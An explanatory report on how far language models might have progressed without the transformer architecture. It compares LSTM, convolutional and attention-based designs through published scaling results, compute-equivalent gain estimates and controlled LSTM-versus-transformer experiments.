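# How far language models would have come without the transformer

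## Language models before the transformer, and what the counterfactual removes

A language model is a program that estimates how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far. Almost all large language models today are transformers, a neural network design that eight researchers, most of them at Google, published in June 2017. Before then, the leading language models were recurrent networks, which read a text piece by piece and keep what they have read in a state of fixed size. A smaller line of work used convolutional networks, which slide a window over neighboring words.

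The counterfactual question is how far language modeling would have come without the transformer if older designs had received the same growth in computing power. The answer depends on what is removed, because the transformer's best-known ingredient, an operation called attention, was nearly three years old and already widely used when the transformer was introduced in June 2017.

### Predicting the next token

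Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. They split the probability of a whole text into a chain of next-token predictions:

$$p(w_1,\dots,w_N)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

Training runs the network over real text and adjusts its internal numbers, the parameters, so that the tokens that actually came next receive higher probability. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$ over those tokens, so lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct token a probability of 1 in 30 has a loss of $\ln 30$, about 3.4. Older papers tend to report perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the loss. A perplexity of 30 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely words. In *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues (2016) reached that score with their best single model. The best earlier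 model had scored 51.3, so the loss fell from 3.94 to 3.40. These figures can be compared only between models with the same test set and vocabulary, since predicting a fragment of a word is usually easier than predicting a whole one.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, by a common rule of thumb, so a model with 100 million parameters that trains on 2 billion tokens uses about $1.2\times10^{18}$ FLOP. Two networks can need the same compute while one finishes training much sooner, because more of its operations can run in parallel.

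### Recurrence, convolution and attention

Every language model needs a backbone, a main stack of layers that carries information from earlier tokens to the point where the next prediction happens. The recurrent network that led the field was the LSTM, short for long short-term memory. At step $t$ it takes a vector $x_t$ for the current token and its own previous output $h_{t-1}$, and computes, in a condensed form of the equations that Merity, Keskar and Socher (2017), in *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models*, set out:

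$$g_t=\sigma(W_g\,x_t+U_g\,h_{t-1})\quad\text{for each gate } g\in\{f,i,o\}$$

$$c_t=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot\tanh(W_c\,x_t+U_c\,h_{t-1})$$

$$h_t=o_t\odot\tanh(c_t)$$

The $W$ and $U$ are learned matrices, $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The vector $c_t$ is the memory. The gate $f_t$ sets how much of each old entry is kept, $i_t$ sets how much new content (the $\tanh$ term in the second line) is added, and $o_t$ sets how much of the result is passed to the rest of the network. If $f_t$ stays at 0.99 for an entry, about 60% of the entry's content remains after 50 tokens; at 0.9, half a percent remains. The memory also has a fixed number of entries, however long the text is. The models that Merity and colleagues trained had 1,150 in each hidden layer.

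A convolutional layer keeps no running memory. It computes each position from a window of $k$ neighbors in the layer below. For a model that may only look backward, the layer that Gehring, Auli and colleagues (2017), in *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning*, used comes to

$$h_i^{l}=v\big(W^{l}[h_{i-k+1}^{l-1},\dots,h_i^{l-1}]+b^{l}\big)+h_i^{l-1}$$

where $v$ is a simple gate and the same weights apply at every position. Stacking widens the view: six layers of width 5 cover 25 tokens, and each further layer adds four. At that rate a view of 1,000 tokens would take 250 layers. Dilated convolutions, which skip tokens at regular intervals, widen the window much faster, but as *You Could’ve Invented Transformers*, an outline for a tutorial, points out, information from a distant token still has to survive many layers before it becomes useful.

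Attention came out of machine translation. Neural translation systems of 2014 used one recurrent network to compress the source sentence into a single vector and another to write the translation from that vector, and quality fell off sharply on long sentences. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept a vector $h_j$ for every source word instead. Before writing word $i$, their system scores each stored vector against the current state $s_{i-1}$, turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and takes the average:

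$$e_{ij}=a(s_{i-1},h_j),\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k\exp(e_{ik})},\qquad c_i=\sum_j\alpha_{ij}h_j$$

The scoring function $a$ is a small network trained with the rest of the model. (The $c_i$ here is the averaged vector, unrelated to the LSTM's memory.) With three stored vectors and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights depend on what the vectors contain, so a relevant word forty positions back can get more weight than the one just before. The encoder and decoder were still recurrent networks, but with attention they no longer had to pass a whole sentence through one vector.

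### What the 2017 paper took away

In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues removed the recurrent and convolutional layers and let attention do all the work of moving information between positions. In self-attention the tokens of a text attend to one another. Each token's vector yields a query, a key and a value, and with these packed into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ a layer computes

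$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The softmax exponentiates and normalizes the scores, as in the 2014 formula, and the result is again a weighted average. A scaled dot product replaces the small scoring network because hardware multiplies matrices very fast. When the model generates text, a mask hides all later tokens from each position. A weighted average ignores the order of the tokens, so the transformer also adds a position signal to each token's vector.

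The transformer's practical gain was in training. The whole training text is available from the start, so in principle a network could process all positions at once. An LSTM cannot, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, because although the token vectors can all be ready together, computing the hidden state $h_2$ requires $h_1$, $h_3$ requires $h_2$, and so on through the text. The backward pass that adjusts the weights has the same dependency in reverse. Training time therefore grows with the length of the text, and adding processors does not shorten this sequential part. In a self-attention layer, no position needs another position's output from the same layer, so all positions can be computed at once. When generating new text, a transformer still produces one token at a time, as an LSTM does.

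Vaswani and colleagues compared the layer types for a text of $n$ tokens, vectors of size $d$ and windows of width $k$:

| Layer | Operations | Steps that must run in order | Longest path between two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | $n^2 d$ | constant | constant |
| Recurrent | $n d^2$ | $n$ | $n$ |
| Convolutional | $k n d^2$ | constant | $\log_k n$, if dilated |

Convolutional networks already trained in parallel, so the transformer's novelty was to combine parallel training with a direct connection between any two tokens. These connections make the number of operations in self-attention grow with the square of the text's length. With vectors of size 512, as in the smaller of the original transformers, self-attention needs about a tenth as many operations as a recurrent layer on a 50-token sentence, but ten times as many on a 5,120-token text.

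### The field in mid-2017

Translation had the most advanced systems. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) described a production system with eight LSTM layers to read the source sentence, eight to write the translation, and attention between the two. Recurrence shaped the whole design. To get some parallelism, the engineers put each layer on its own graphics processor (GPU) and let it start before the layer below had finished. As a result, only the bottom layer could read the sentence in both directions. They also had to drive attention from the bottom layer of the writing network, because using the top layer would have removed all parallelism there. Plain LSTM stacks worked well up to four layers but very poorly beyond eight, so Wu and colleagues made deeper stacks workable by adding shortcuts that carry each layer's input past it.

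In May 2017, a month before the transformer paper, Gehring and colleagues at Facebook published a fully convolutional translation system with attention in every decoder layer. It outscored Google's LSTM system on two standard language pairs and processed all positions in a sequence at once during training.

Language modeling itself was more conservative. The best single model of Jozefowicz and colleagues had no attention, and 820 million of its 1.04 billion parameters were in the output layer, which scored a vocabulary of nearly 800,000 words. That left about 220 million for everything else. LSTM language models were still improving when the transformer arrived. In August 2017, Merity and colleagues set new records on much smaller test sets with an ordinary three-layer LSTM and better training methods, beating more elaborate recurrent cells, including one designed by an automated search.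 They lowered perplexity further by adding a cache that compares the current state with recent ones and favors the words that followed them, which is effectively attention.

### Three counterfactuals

"No transformer" can mean at least three things, and the answers differ a good deal.

In version (a), language models remain LSTMs of the 2017 design, without attention, and change only in size. This version is the easiest to test. For example, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared transformers with a one-layer LSTM without attention, a generic design that they note would have been available in 2012. But version (a) is hard to believe as history, because researchers without the transformer would still have had the 2014 paper on attention, Google's translation system, and the caches that language modelers were already attaching to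 their LSTMs. Its results are therefore best read as the pessimistic end of the range.

In version (b), the main case, researchers use attention as freely as they did in 2017, but the backbone remains recurrent or convolutional. Such a model may even attend to its own earlier text; Vaswani and colleagues cite earlier uses of self-attention in reading comprehension and summarization. However, nobody replaces the backbone with stacked self-attention.

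Version (c) adds the passage of time. Without transformers, researchers would have kept working on recurrence, presumably in greater numbers than they did. They might have found the linear recurrence, an update that is linear in the previous state, which allows all positions to train in parallel. Real models of this kind are the best evidence for version (c), but they are imperfect evidence because their designers could borrow from years of transformer research. Nobody can say how much of that research people would have worked out without transformers, or how soon.

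Versions (b) and (c) also raise the question of what counts as a transformer. *You Could've Invented Transformers* presents an invented history from word counts through convolutions to self-attention, in which each step fixes a fault in the one before. It is a teaching device written with hindsight, and the outline itself attributes the real discovery to a lot of trial and error. Still, it makes the idea look close at hand in 2017. If another group had published the same design in 2018, the delay would have been only about a year, leaving little to discuss. The counterfactual therefore has to stipulate that nobody takes the last step. It allows hybrid models, which have mostly recurrent or convolutional layers and a few attention layers, but excludes a pure stack of self-attention. This line is somewhat arbitrary, and the more attention a hybrid contains, the less its success shows about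 how far language models would have come without the transformer.

Someone who pictures version (a) and someone who pictures version (c) can give very different answers without disagreeing about a single experiment.

All three versions initially assume that training compute would have grown as it did in reality. This is generous to networks that are slow to train on parallel hardware, and investors might have paid for less compute if the results had been weaker. The report tests this assumption separately later, but holding compute equal first makes it possible to compare the designs themselves.

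### Measuring the distance between two designs

Even an ideal predictor of text would have some loss, because writers could often have continued in more than one way. A model's excess loss is its loss above that floor. Gundlach and colleagues put the floor at 1.9 for the web text in their experiments, so a model with a loss of 2.9 has an excess loss of 1.0. The floor is estimated by fitting curves rather than observed directly, and the fits they cite from other work on similar text range from 1.68 to 2.01. Two models with the same average loss can also differ in ability, for example at retrieving a name from far back in the text.

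As training compute $C$ grows, excess loss tends to fall along a power law:

$$L-L_{\text{floor}}=A\,C^{-a}$$

With a scaling exponent $a$ of 0.10, ten times the compute cuts excess loss by 21%. Halving excess loss takes about 1,000 times the compute at that exponent and about 20,000 times at 0.07. Small differences in $a$ therefore have a large effect over the range of compute that language models have covered since 2017.

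Compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a better design reduces the compute needed to reach a given result. If an LSTM needs $10^{20}$ FLOP to reach some loss and a transformer needs $10^{19}$, the gain is 10. The research group Epoch AI describes this as a leftward shift in the curve of capability against compute. The gain is the same at every scale if the two designs share an exponent, since their curves are then parallel, but it grows with scale if the better design also has the steeper curve. Because the gain can vary with scale, Gundlach and colleagues define it as a function $f(C)$, where the better design matches the worse one's result at compute $C$ using only $C/f(C)$.

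Setting the two power laws equal shows how fast it grows. If the older design has exponent $a$ and the newer one exponent $b$, then

$$f(C)\propto C^{\,1-a/b}$$

With the illustrative exponents of 0.07 and 0.10, the gain grows as $C^{0.3}$, where $C$ is the older design's compute, so it doubles with every tenfold increase in $C$. A gain of 10 at $10^{18}$ FLOP would become roughly 630 at $10^{24}$ FLOP.

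That calculation starts from the older design's compute budget. The counterfactual usually starts instead from the compute a real transformer used, and the question is how much more an LSTM would have needed to match it. With the same two exponents, the gain then grows about 2.7-fold for every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute. A multiplier can therefore be very misleading if it is quoted without the compute level and the design that level refers to.

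## Estimates drawn from published results

The easiest way to estimate the transformer's advantage is to gather published results and look for a shift when transformers arrive. These results cover hundreds of real models, but nobody designed them as a comparison. Estimates based on them range from about 3 to 60 times less compute, and much of that spread comes from how people interpret the results.

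### A trend across 231 models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected more than 400 models from about 200 papers and tested 25 of the models themselves. The analysis needed each model's test perplexity, publication date, parameter count $N$ and number of training tokens $D$, which were available for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The perplexities were measured on three long-standing test sets, Penn Treebank and two collections of Wikipedia articles.

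The analysis starts from a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to transformers in 2022. It splits the loss into a floor $E$, a part due to limited model size and a part due to limited data. Ho and colleagues then let both parts shrink with time $t$, counted in years from a fixed starting date:

$$L=E+A\,N^{-\alpha}\,e^{-\alpha_{\text{year}}t}+B\,D^{-\beta}\,e^{-\beta_{\text{year}}t}$$

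Better methods therefore act like extra parameters or extra data. A year of progress multiplies the effective data by $e^{\beta_{\text{year}}/\beta}$, so effective data doubles every $T_D=(\beta/\beta_{\text{year}})\ln 2$ years. Effective parameters have a doubling time $T_N$ of the same form. Since compute is about $6ND$, the two rates add:

$$\frac{1}{T_C}=\frac{1}{T_N}+\frac{1}{T_D}$$

In the version Ho and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference in late 2024, the preferred fit has $\beta=0.030$ and $\beta_{\text{year}}=0.038$. In that fit, effective data doubles every 6.6 months and progress on the parameter side is close to zero, so nearly the whole trend depends on the ratio of two small and uncertain numbers. They estimated that effective compute doubles every 6.1 months when they resampled the data, and every 7.5 months when they pooled many alternative versions of the model.

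Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 90% interval of roughly 2 to 22 months. That is a 2.8-fold saving each year. Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a factor of about 22,000, though they point out that their data contain no gain of that size.

Growth in compute mattered more than better methods. Ho and colleagues credit larger models and datasets with 60 to 95% of the improvement over the period. Their illustrative breakdown of the step from a 2016 LSTM to a 2018 transformer assigns 83% to the larger number of parameters and 18% to better use of data. These figures give some support to skepticism about the transformer's importance, but Ho and colleagues note that the transformer may have made the extra parameters worthwhile, in which case it deserves part of the credit assigned to size.

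### The transformer's share

To isolate the transformer's effect, Ho and colleagues divided their data into 103 transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks such as LSTMs. They multiplied the predicted loss of every transformer by a single constant between 0 and 1, which they fitted to the data. The fitted constant corresponds to a 5.4% reduction in loss, with a 90% interval of 3.8 to 6.9%. Their preferred models set the floor $E$ to zero, so the reduction applies to the whole loss. A loss of 3.0 would fall to 2.84, which lowers perplexity from 20 to 17.

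The next step was to calculate how much smaller a transformer's $N$ and $D$ could be before this advantage disappeared. This gave a compute-equivalent gain of 9.6 (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5) at $10^{25}$ FLOP and 8.4 at $10^{22}$ FLOP. The March 2024 preprint reported a gain of 7.2 (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7), and the summary of the conference version still gives the older range of 3 to 46.

A 5.4% drop in loss can be equivalent to 9.6 times the compute only because the fitted curve is very flat. That gain implies that loss falls roughly as $C^{-0.025}$ near $10^{25}$ FLOP. On a curve of $C^{-0.05}$, the approximate slope that Ho and colleagues report for their main model, the same drop would be equivalent to 3 times the compute. The multiplier is only as reliable as the slope, which is extrapolated here. Of the models with known training compute, 90% used less than about $1.1\times10^{22}$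 FLOP, roughly 1/900 of the level at which the 9.6-fold gain applies.

The fit also assumes that transformers and other models share the same exponents, so it cannot show the transformer's advantage growing with compute, a possibility that matters a great deal for the counterfactual. Ho and colleagues tried versions in which the exponents could vary, and these predicted held-out models about as well as the preferred one, because the published record is too noisy to choose between them. They also did not control for the length of text that each model could see, and longer texts may favor transformers.

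Gundlach and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues for a 60-fold gain from the switch to transformers, but Ho and colleagues' fit contains no such figure. It probably comes from an example in the same paper by Ho and colleagues, taken from earlier work by Hernandez and Brown, in which a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute. The 2014 system was a recurrent network without attention, so the 61-fold reduction includes three years of progress in translation, including the introduction of attention. It may be a fair figure for version (a) of the counterfactual, but it is too large for version (b), where researchers keep attention.

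### "Almost two years of algorithmic progress"

Epoch AI, where most of the team worked, summarizes the transformer's contribution as almost two years of algorithmic progress. The unit is easy to misread. It compares the transformer's gain with the average yearly gain from all improvements in method, on a logarithmic scale. With a total gain of about 20,000 over nine years,

$$\frac{\ln 9.6}{\ln 20{,}000}\approx 0.23,\qquad 0.23\times 9\ \text{years}\approx 2\ \text{years}$$

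The preprint's lower multiplier gives 1.8 years. The calculation leaves out growth in compute and what researchers would have done instead, so neither figure is a forecast that language models would have arrived two years late.

The average yearly gain also includes the transformer. If its factor of 9.6 is removed from the total, the remaining methods halve the required compute only every ten months or so, and they would need about 2.7 years to make up the difference. The interval around the trend matters even more, because a gain of 9.6 equals about seven months of progress if the halving time is 2 months and six years if it is 22 months. Ho and colleagues tried to measure the trend directly on the models that were not transformers, which is close to what the counterfactual needs. Those models made up half the data, which was too little, and the 90% interval for the doubling time ran from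 −11.7 to 8.0 months, which does not even establish that there was progress.

The estimate in years of progress is more reliable in one respect than the compute multiplier. The conversion from loss to compute uses the same flat slope for the transformer's gain and the yearly gain, so an error in the slope largely cancels when one is divided by the other. A rough check using loss directly gives a similar answer. According to the preprint, an average year of progress lowers perplexity by around 10%, or loss by about 0.105. In that version, the transformer cut loss by 4.6%, which is about 0.16 for a model with a loss of 3.5, or about a year and a half of progress.

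Epoch AI lists among the study's limitations that its model cannot reliably estimate the effect of specific innovations, which include the transformer.

### Whitfill's objection

The fitted trend assumes that everybody who trained a model in a given year had equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, asks what happens when that is false and laboratories take the quality of their methods into account in deciding how much data and compute to use. If only the data term matters, the true relationship is

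$$\ln L=\ln B-\beta\ln D-\beta_{\text{year}}\,t-\beta\,\varepsilon$$

$\varepsilon$ measures how far a laboratory's methods are ahead of or behind that year's average, and the regression omits it. If laboratories with better methods tend to use less data, they reach a low loss with small datasets. Data then looks less useful than it is, so the estimate of $\beta$ is too low and the estimated rate of progress, $\beta_{\text{year}}/\beta$, is too high. If the best laboratories also have the most data, the estimate of $\beta$ is too high and the regression understates progress.

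Whitfill thinks the bias could plausibly go in either direction. A company with a strong data operation is probably good at algorithms too, but a company that already leads with a modest dataset has little reason to pay for a huge one. Controlled experiments, which avoid this bias by keeping the methods fixed, put $\beta$ at about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in the preprint by Ho and colleagues. This comparison favors a downward bias in the preprint's estimate. As a first approximation, the trend therefore overstates progress by a factor of about nine.

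Because the factor of nine divides an exponential rate, it would stretch the halving time from eight months to six years and shrink the gain from 2014 to 2023 from a factor of 22,000 to about 3. Whitfill warns that the two values of $\beta$ could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues point out that most of their models fall in a range of compute where a steep and a shallow scaling law look much alike. There is also some direct evidence against the full correction. When Ho and colleagues looked for later models that matched an earlier one with less compute, they found halving times of 11 to 17 months between 2019 and 2023. That method rests on a handful of models, but its results are hard to reconcile with a halving time of six years.

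Whitfill also ran simulations on the real dates and dataset sizes, with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. A correlation of 0.5 between data and hidden quality produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93%. The exact estimates depend on the assumed differences between laboratories, and Whitfill advises against taking them too seriously.

Anson Ho, a co-lead author on the original study, has since called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". In a February 2026 article for Epoch AI, Ho keeps the central estimate of a threefold saving per year but gives it a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64. Ho also suspects that better training data accounts for most of the improvement usually credited to algorithms. If so, that part of the trend would have continued without the transformer, because cleaner text would have helped an LSTM too.

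Whitfill's note concerns the overall trend and does not recompute the transformer's gain, but the same weakness affects that estimate. If the true curve is steeper than the fitted one, a 5.4% drop in loss is equivalent to less than a 9.6-fold increase in compute.

### The translation table

The transformer's gain in compute efficiency can also be estimated without a regression. Vaswani and colleagues (2017) published a table comparing the training compute of their transformers with that of the best earlier translation systems. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) estimated a gain of 20 to 50 times directly from that table in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. Josephson (2025), a member of the same team, gives 10 to 50 times at large scale in the article *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*

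The main rows are below. The scores are BLEU, which measures how closely a translation overlaps with human ones on a scale from 0 to 100. An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained copies of a model. In a mixture of experts, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks.

| System | English–German score | Training FLOP | English–French score | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
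| Google LSTM with attention | 24.6 | $2.3\times10^{19}$ | 39.9 | $1.4\times10^{20}$ |
| LSTM with attention and mixture of experts | 26.0 | $2.0\times10^{19}$ | 40.6 | $1.2\times10^{20}$ |
| Facebook convolutional, with attention | 25.2 | $9.6\times10^{18}$ | 40.5 | $1.5\times10^{20}$ |
| Google LSTM, ensemble | 26.3 | $1.8\times10^{20}$ | 41.2 | $1.1\times10^{21}$ |
| Facebook convolutional, ensemble | 26.4 | $7.7\times10^{19}$ | 41.3 | $1.2\times10^{21}$ |
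| Transformer, base | 27.3 | $3.3\times10^{18}$ | 38.1 | $3.3\times10^{18}$ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | $2.3\times10^{19}$ | 41.8 | $2.3\times10^{19}$ |

Sanderson and colleagues get the lower end of their estimate, 23, by dividing $7.7\times10^{19}$ by $3.3\times10^{18}$, the training compute of the base transformer. They describe the larger number as the training compute of the best English-to-French system without a transformer, but in the table it belongs to Facebook's English-to-German ensemble. The mistake matters because the base transformer scored below every earlier system on French, so it cannot have matched any of them with a twentieth of the compute. They get the upper end, 52, by dividing $1.2\times10^{21}$, the training compute of Facebook's French ensemble, by $2.3\times10^{19}$, that of the big transformer.

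Both ratios compare a single transformer with an ensemble. Each ensemble in the table took about eight times as much training compute as the corresponding single model. Facebook's German system gained 1.2 points from ensembling. Much of the transformer's apparent advantage therefore comes from the extra compute used by the ensembles.

Single models give smaller ratios. On German, the base transformer used 7 times less compute than Google's LSTM, 6 times less than the mixture of experts, and 3 times less than Facebook's convolutional system. On French, the big transformer used 5 to 6.5 times less than the same three systems. These ratios are minimums because the transformer also scored higher in every case. A straight line between the French scores of the base and big transformers, plotted against the logarithm of compute, gives a rough correction. A transformer on that line would match the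 earlier single models with 10 to 16 times less compute. The line rests on only two points, but the result is close to the 9.6 that Ho and colleagues obtained from quite different data.

A reader who ignores the scores can get almost any answer from this table. The big German transformer saved no compute compared with Google's single LSTM, but it scored nearly four points higher. The base French transformer used 364 times less compute than Facebook's ensemble and scored three points lower.

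There is a case for counting the ensembles. Teams may have averaged eight copies because one much larger recurrent network would not have done better, as Google's trouble with very deep LSTM stacks suggests. If so, the older designs needed ensembling to improve further, and the higher ratios are the relevant ones. The table includes no larger single models, so it can't be used to check this.

Vaswani and colleagues estimated the compute figures by multiplying training time by the number of processors and by an estimate of the rate each type of processor could sustain, rather than by counting operations. For the base transformer, eight processors running for 12 hours at 9.5 trillion operations a second gave $3.3\times10^{18}$ operations. The figure for an LSTM would include any time its processors spent waiting between steps. The ratios therefore reflect both how much arithmetic a design needs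 and how well it keeps the hardware busy, but only the amount of arithmetic matters in a counterfactual that holds training compute equal.

Still, the table improves on the larger dataset in one way, because its earlier systems all used attention and their builders had good hardware and every reason to make them work. It is the closest published match to version (b), although it covers translation rather than language modeling and is limited to around $10^{19}$ to $10^{20}$ FLOP.

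### After 2018

From about 2018, the laboratories with large budgets spent them on transformers. None trained an LSTM with attention using anything like the $3\times10^{23}$ FLOP that OpenAI used for GPT-3, its 2020 transformer. The published record therefore has no suitable rival to compare with transformers at that scale, and no statistical method can supply the missing results. In the 2026 article for Epoch AI, Ho makes the same point about counterfactuals in general, arguing that one cannot tell from past models what would have happened if someone had scaled up GPT-4 tenfold with the techniques of its day.

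The absence of a very large recurrent network does not show that these networks had stopped improving with size. A laboratory choosing a design in 2019 needed only to believe that the transformer was somewhat better, and a gain of 5 or 10 would have been ample reason to drop the LSTM even if it was still improving steadily. Without the transformer, the same laboratory would have had to choose among the older designs or stop scaling. The published results would look the same whether recurrent networks had reached a limit or were still improving but worse than the transformer, and those two possibilities lead to very different estimates of the delay.

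## Scaling experiments that compare LSTMs with transformers

The published record leaves open whether the scaling curves of LSTMs and transformers are parallel or the LSTM's is shallower. Researchers can test this by training both architectures at several sizes on the same data. Such controlled experiments have supported both answers.

### Signs of a widening gap

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained LSTMs and transformers on the same collection of web pages, with the same context of 1,024 tokens. They compared models with equal numbers of parameters, not counting the vocabulary tables. The LSTMs did as well as the transformers on tokens near the start of the context, but they leveled off on later tokens while the transformers kept improving. Both designs use each of these parameters about once per token, so models of equal size need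 roughly the same compute to process the same amount of text. Kaplan and colleagues reported no scaling exponent for the LSTMs, so their experiment doesn't measure how fast the gap grows with model size.

Among the transformers, loss fell as a power of the token's position in the context, with a larger exponent for larger models. A bigger transformer therefore gets more out of text far back in the context. If an LSTM stops benefiting after the early part of the context, it misses more of this improvement as models grow, so its loss would fall more slowly with size.

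Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, directly measured how the gap grew, but on speech. At Amazon's Alexa division, they trained models on 23,000 hours of recorded voice commands to predict ten consecutive slices of the sound signal, each a hundredth of a second long. They compared two sets of models that had the same design except for the stack of layers in the middle, which was made of LSTM layers in one set and transformer layers in the other.

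The LSTM and the transformer approached the same floor, a loss of 0.306. The scaling exponent for training compute was 0.167 for the LSTM and 0.197 for the transformer, so halving the loss above that floor took 64 times the compute with LSTMs and 34 times with transformers. The LSTM did better at small sizes, but Droppo and Elibol expected the transformer to overtake it as both grew. With these exponents, the transformer's compute advantage grows about 1.5-fold for every tenfold increase in its compute, or 12-fold over six orders of magnitude. The gap could well grow faster on text, where a useful word may lie hundreds of tokens back, because predicting a tenth of a second of sound probably depends more on the recent past.

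### Studies that found no change in slope

Before anyone had compared the slopes of the scaling curves for LSTMs and transformers, there was good evidence that a network's design hardly affects its slope. Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu (*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, 2017) trained word-level language models on samples ranging from 0.1% to 40% of a billion-word corpus, and looked for the best model size for each sample. They tried two-layer LSTMs, four-layer LSTMs, and recurrent highway networks, which have a very different internal structure. In every case loss fell as the amount of data to the power of about −0.0656, with exponents that agreed to within about 1%. The four-layer LSTMs were 1.5% worse than the two-layer ones, but improved at the same rate as data increased.

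In the same study, Hestness and colleagues compared two speech recognition systems, one built from convolutional and LSTM layers and the other a recurrent system with attention. Error fell with the amount of data at the same rate in both, with an exponent of 0.299. The larger attention models were easier to train, though, and stayed closer to the trend on big datasets. This suggests that adding attention to a recurrent network might reduce its error without making error fall faster as data increases, but they did not test a transformer.

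Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, tested both designs on translation from English to German. They compared a hybrid, in which a transformer read the source sentence and an LSTM wrote the translation, with two pure transformers, each with about 300 million parameters, on up to 512 million sentence pairs. A single data exponent fitted all three, so a constant factor of extra data could make up for the weaker design. Bansal and colleagues warn that the finding may not hold for very different classes of architecture. The hybrid differs only mildly from a transformer, because its LSTM works from a sentence that a transformer has already processed, and single sentences give the LSTM little chance to forget anything.

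These results conflict less with those of Droppo and Elibol than they seem to, because a data exponent is not a compute exponent. Suppose that one part of the excess loss shrinks with model size as $N^{-\alpha}$ and another part shrinks with data as $D^{-\beta}$. If the trainer divides compute between size and data in the best way, then

$$L-L_{\text{floor}}\propto C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

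Two designs can share the same $\beta$ and still have different compute curves, because one may make poorer use of extra parameters. Hestness and colleagues found the same $\beta$ for two-layer and four-layer LSTMs, but the best model size grew with dataset size $D$ as $D^{0.69}$ for the two-layer networks and $D^{0.78}$ for the four-layer ones. If each run makes the same number of passes over its data, compute grows as the product of model size and dataset size. Loss then falls slightly faster with compute for the two-layer networks, with an exponent of 0.039 compared with 0.037 for the four-layer ones.

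Comparing exponents from separate studies does not settle the question either, because the exponent also depends on the text and how it is split into tokens. Kaplan and colleagues found a data exponent of 0.095 for transformers, while Baidu's recurrent networks had an exponent of 0.066 when they predicted words and 0.094 when they predicted characters. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained transformers on progressively simplified versions of natural language and found that the exponent shifted steadily with the complexity of the text. To isolate the effect of the architecture, an experiment has to train both kinds of network on the same text with the same tokens.

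### The comparison on web text

Gundlach and colleagues compared LSTMs with transformers and fitted compute curves to both designs. They trained three kinds of model on C4, a large collection of web text, in sequences of 128 tokens: a one-layer LSTM without attention, a 2017-style transformer, and a modern transformer. The modern transformer differs from the 2017 style in its activation function, normalization, position signal and learning-rate schedule. Each kind ranged in width from 32 to 256, and the largest transformers had 29 million parameters.

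Gundlach and colleagues took most of the LSTM's settings from a 2017 study by Melis and colleagues, who carefully tuned LSTMs of about 10 million parameters. They turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training to prevent memorization. Dropout does more harm than good when the model never sees the same text twice, and removing it cut the loss of a 3.3-million-parameter LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. They tuned the learning rate on at least four sizes of each design, with equal effort for each, and used the trend to choose the rate for the other sizes. They trained every model on up to 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual recommendation, so that no run would stop before its most efficient point.

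They then took the best loss at each level of compute, subtracted the floor of 1.9, and fitted a power law. The exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the 2017-style transformer and 0.093 for the modern one.

The two transformers serve as a control for the comparison with the LSTM. At small scale, the modern version needed 1.33 times less compute than the older one, and their exponents are so close that the gap would only double over seven orders of magnitude. The LSTM's slope was clearly different from the transformer's, which four well-regarded improvements together hardly changed, as Hestness and colleagues would have predicted.

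At a loss of 5.3, the fitted curves give the modern transformer a compute-equivalent gain of 7.9 over the LSTM. At a loss of 4.4, the gain is 29. The growth follows from the exponents, because excess loss falls from 3.4 to 2.5 between those two points:

$$\left(\frac{3.4}{2.5}\right)^{1/0.067\,-\,1/0.093}\approx 3.6$$

### Extending the curves to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate these curves along the historical growth in compute. For 2017, the gain from switching to transformers is about 77. Their growth rate of 4.2-fold a year implies compute of roughly $2\times10^{18}$ FLOP in that year. For 2023, they use $1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP, the trend value for notable models, and estimate a gain of 352 from the LSTM to the early transformer. Later improvements bring the total gain to 3,360.

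The paper has changed since it first appeared in 2025, and commentators still quote the older and mostly larger figures.

| Compute-equivalent gain over the LSTM | First version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer, at a loss of 5.3 | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| Modern transformer, at a loss of 4.4 | 26 | 29 |
| Switch to transformers, 2017 compute | 91 | 77 |
| Early transformer, 2023 compute | 725 | 352 |
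| All improvements, 2023 compute | 6,930 | 3,360 |

The revision widened the gap at small scale and halved the extrapolated gap, which is reason enough to treat the bottom rows as rough estimates.

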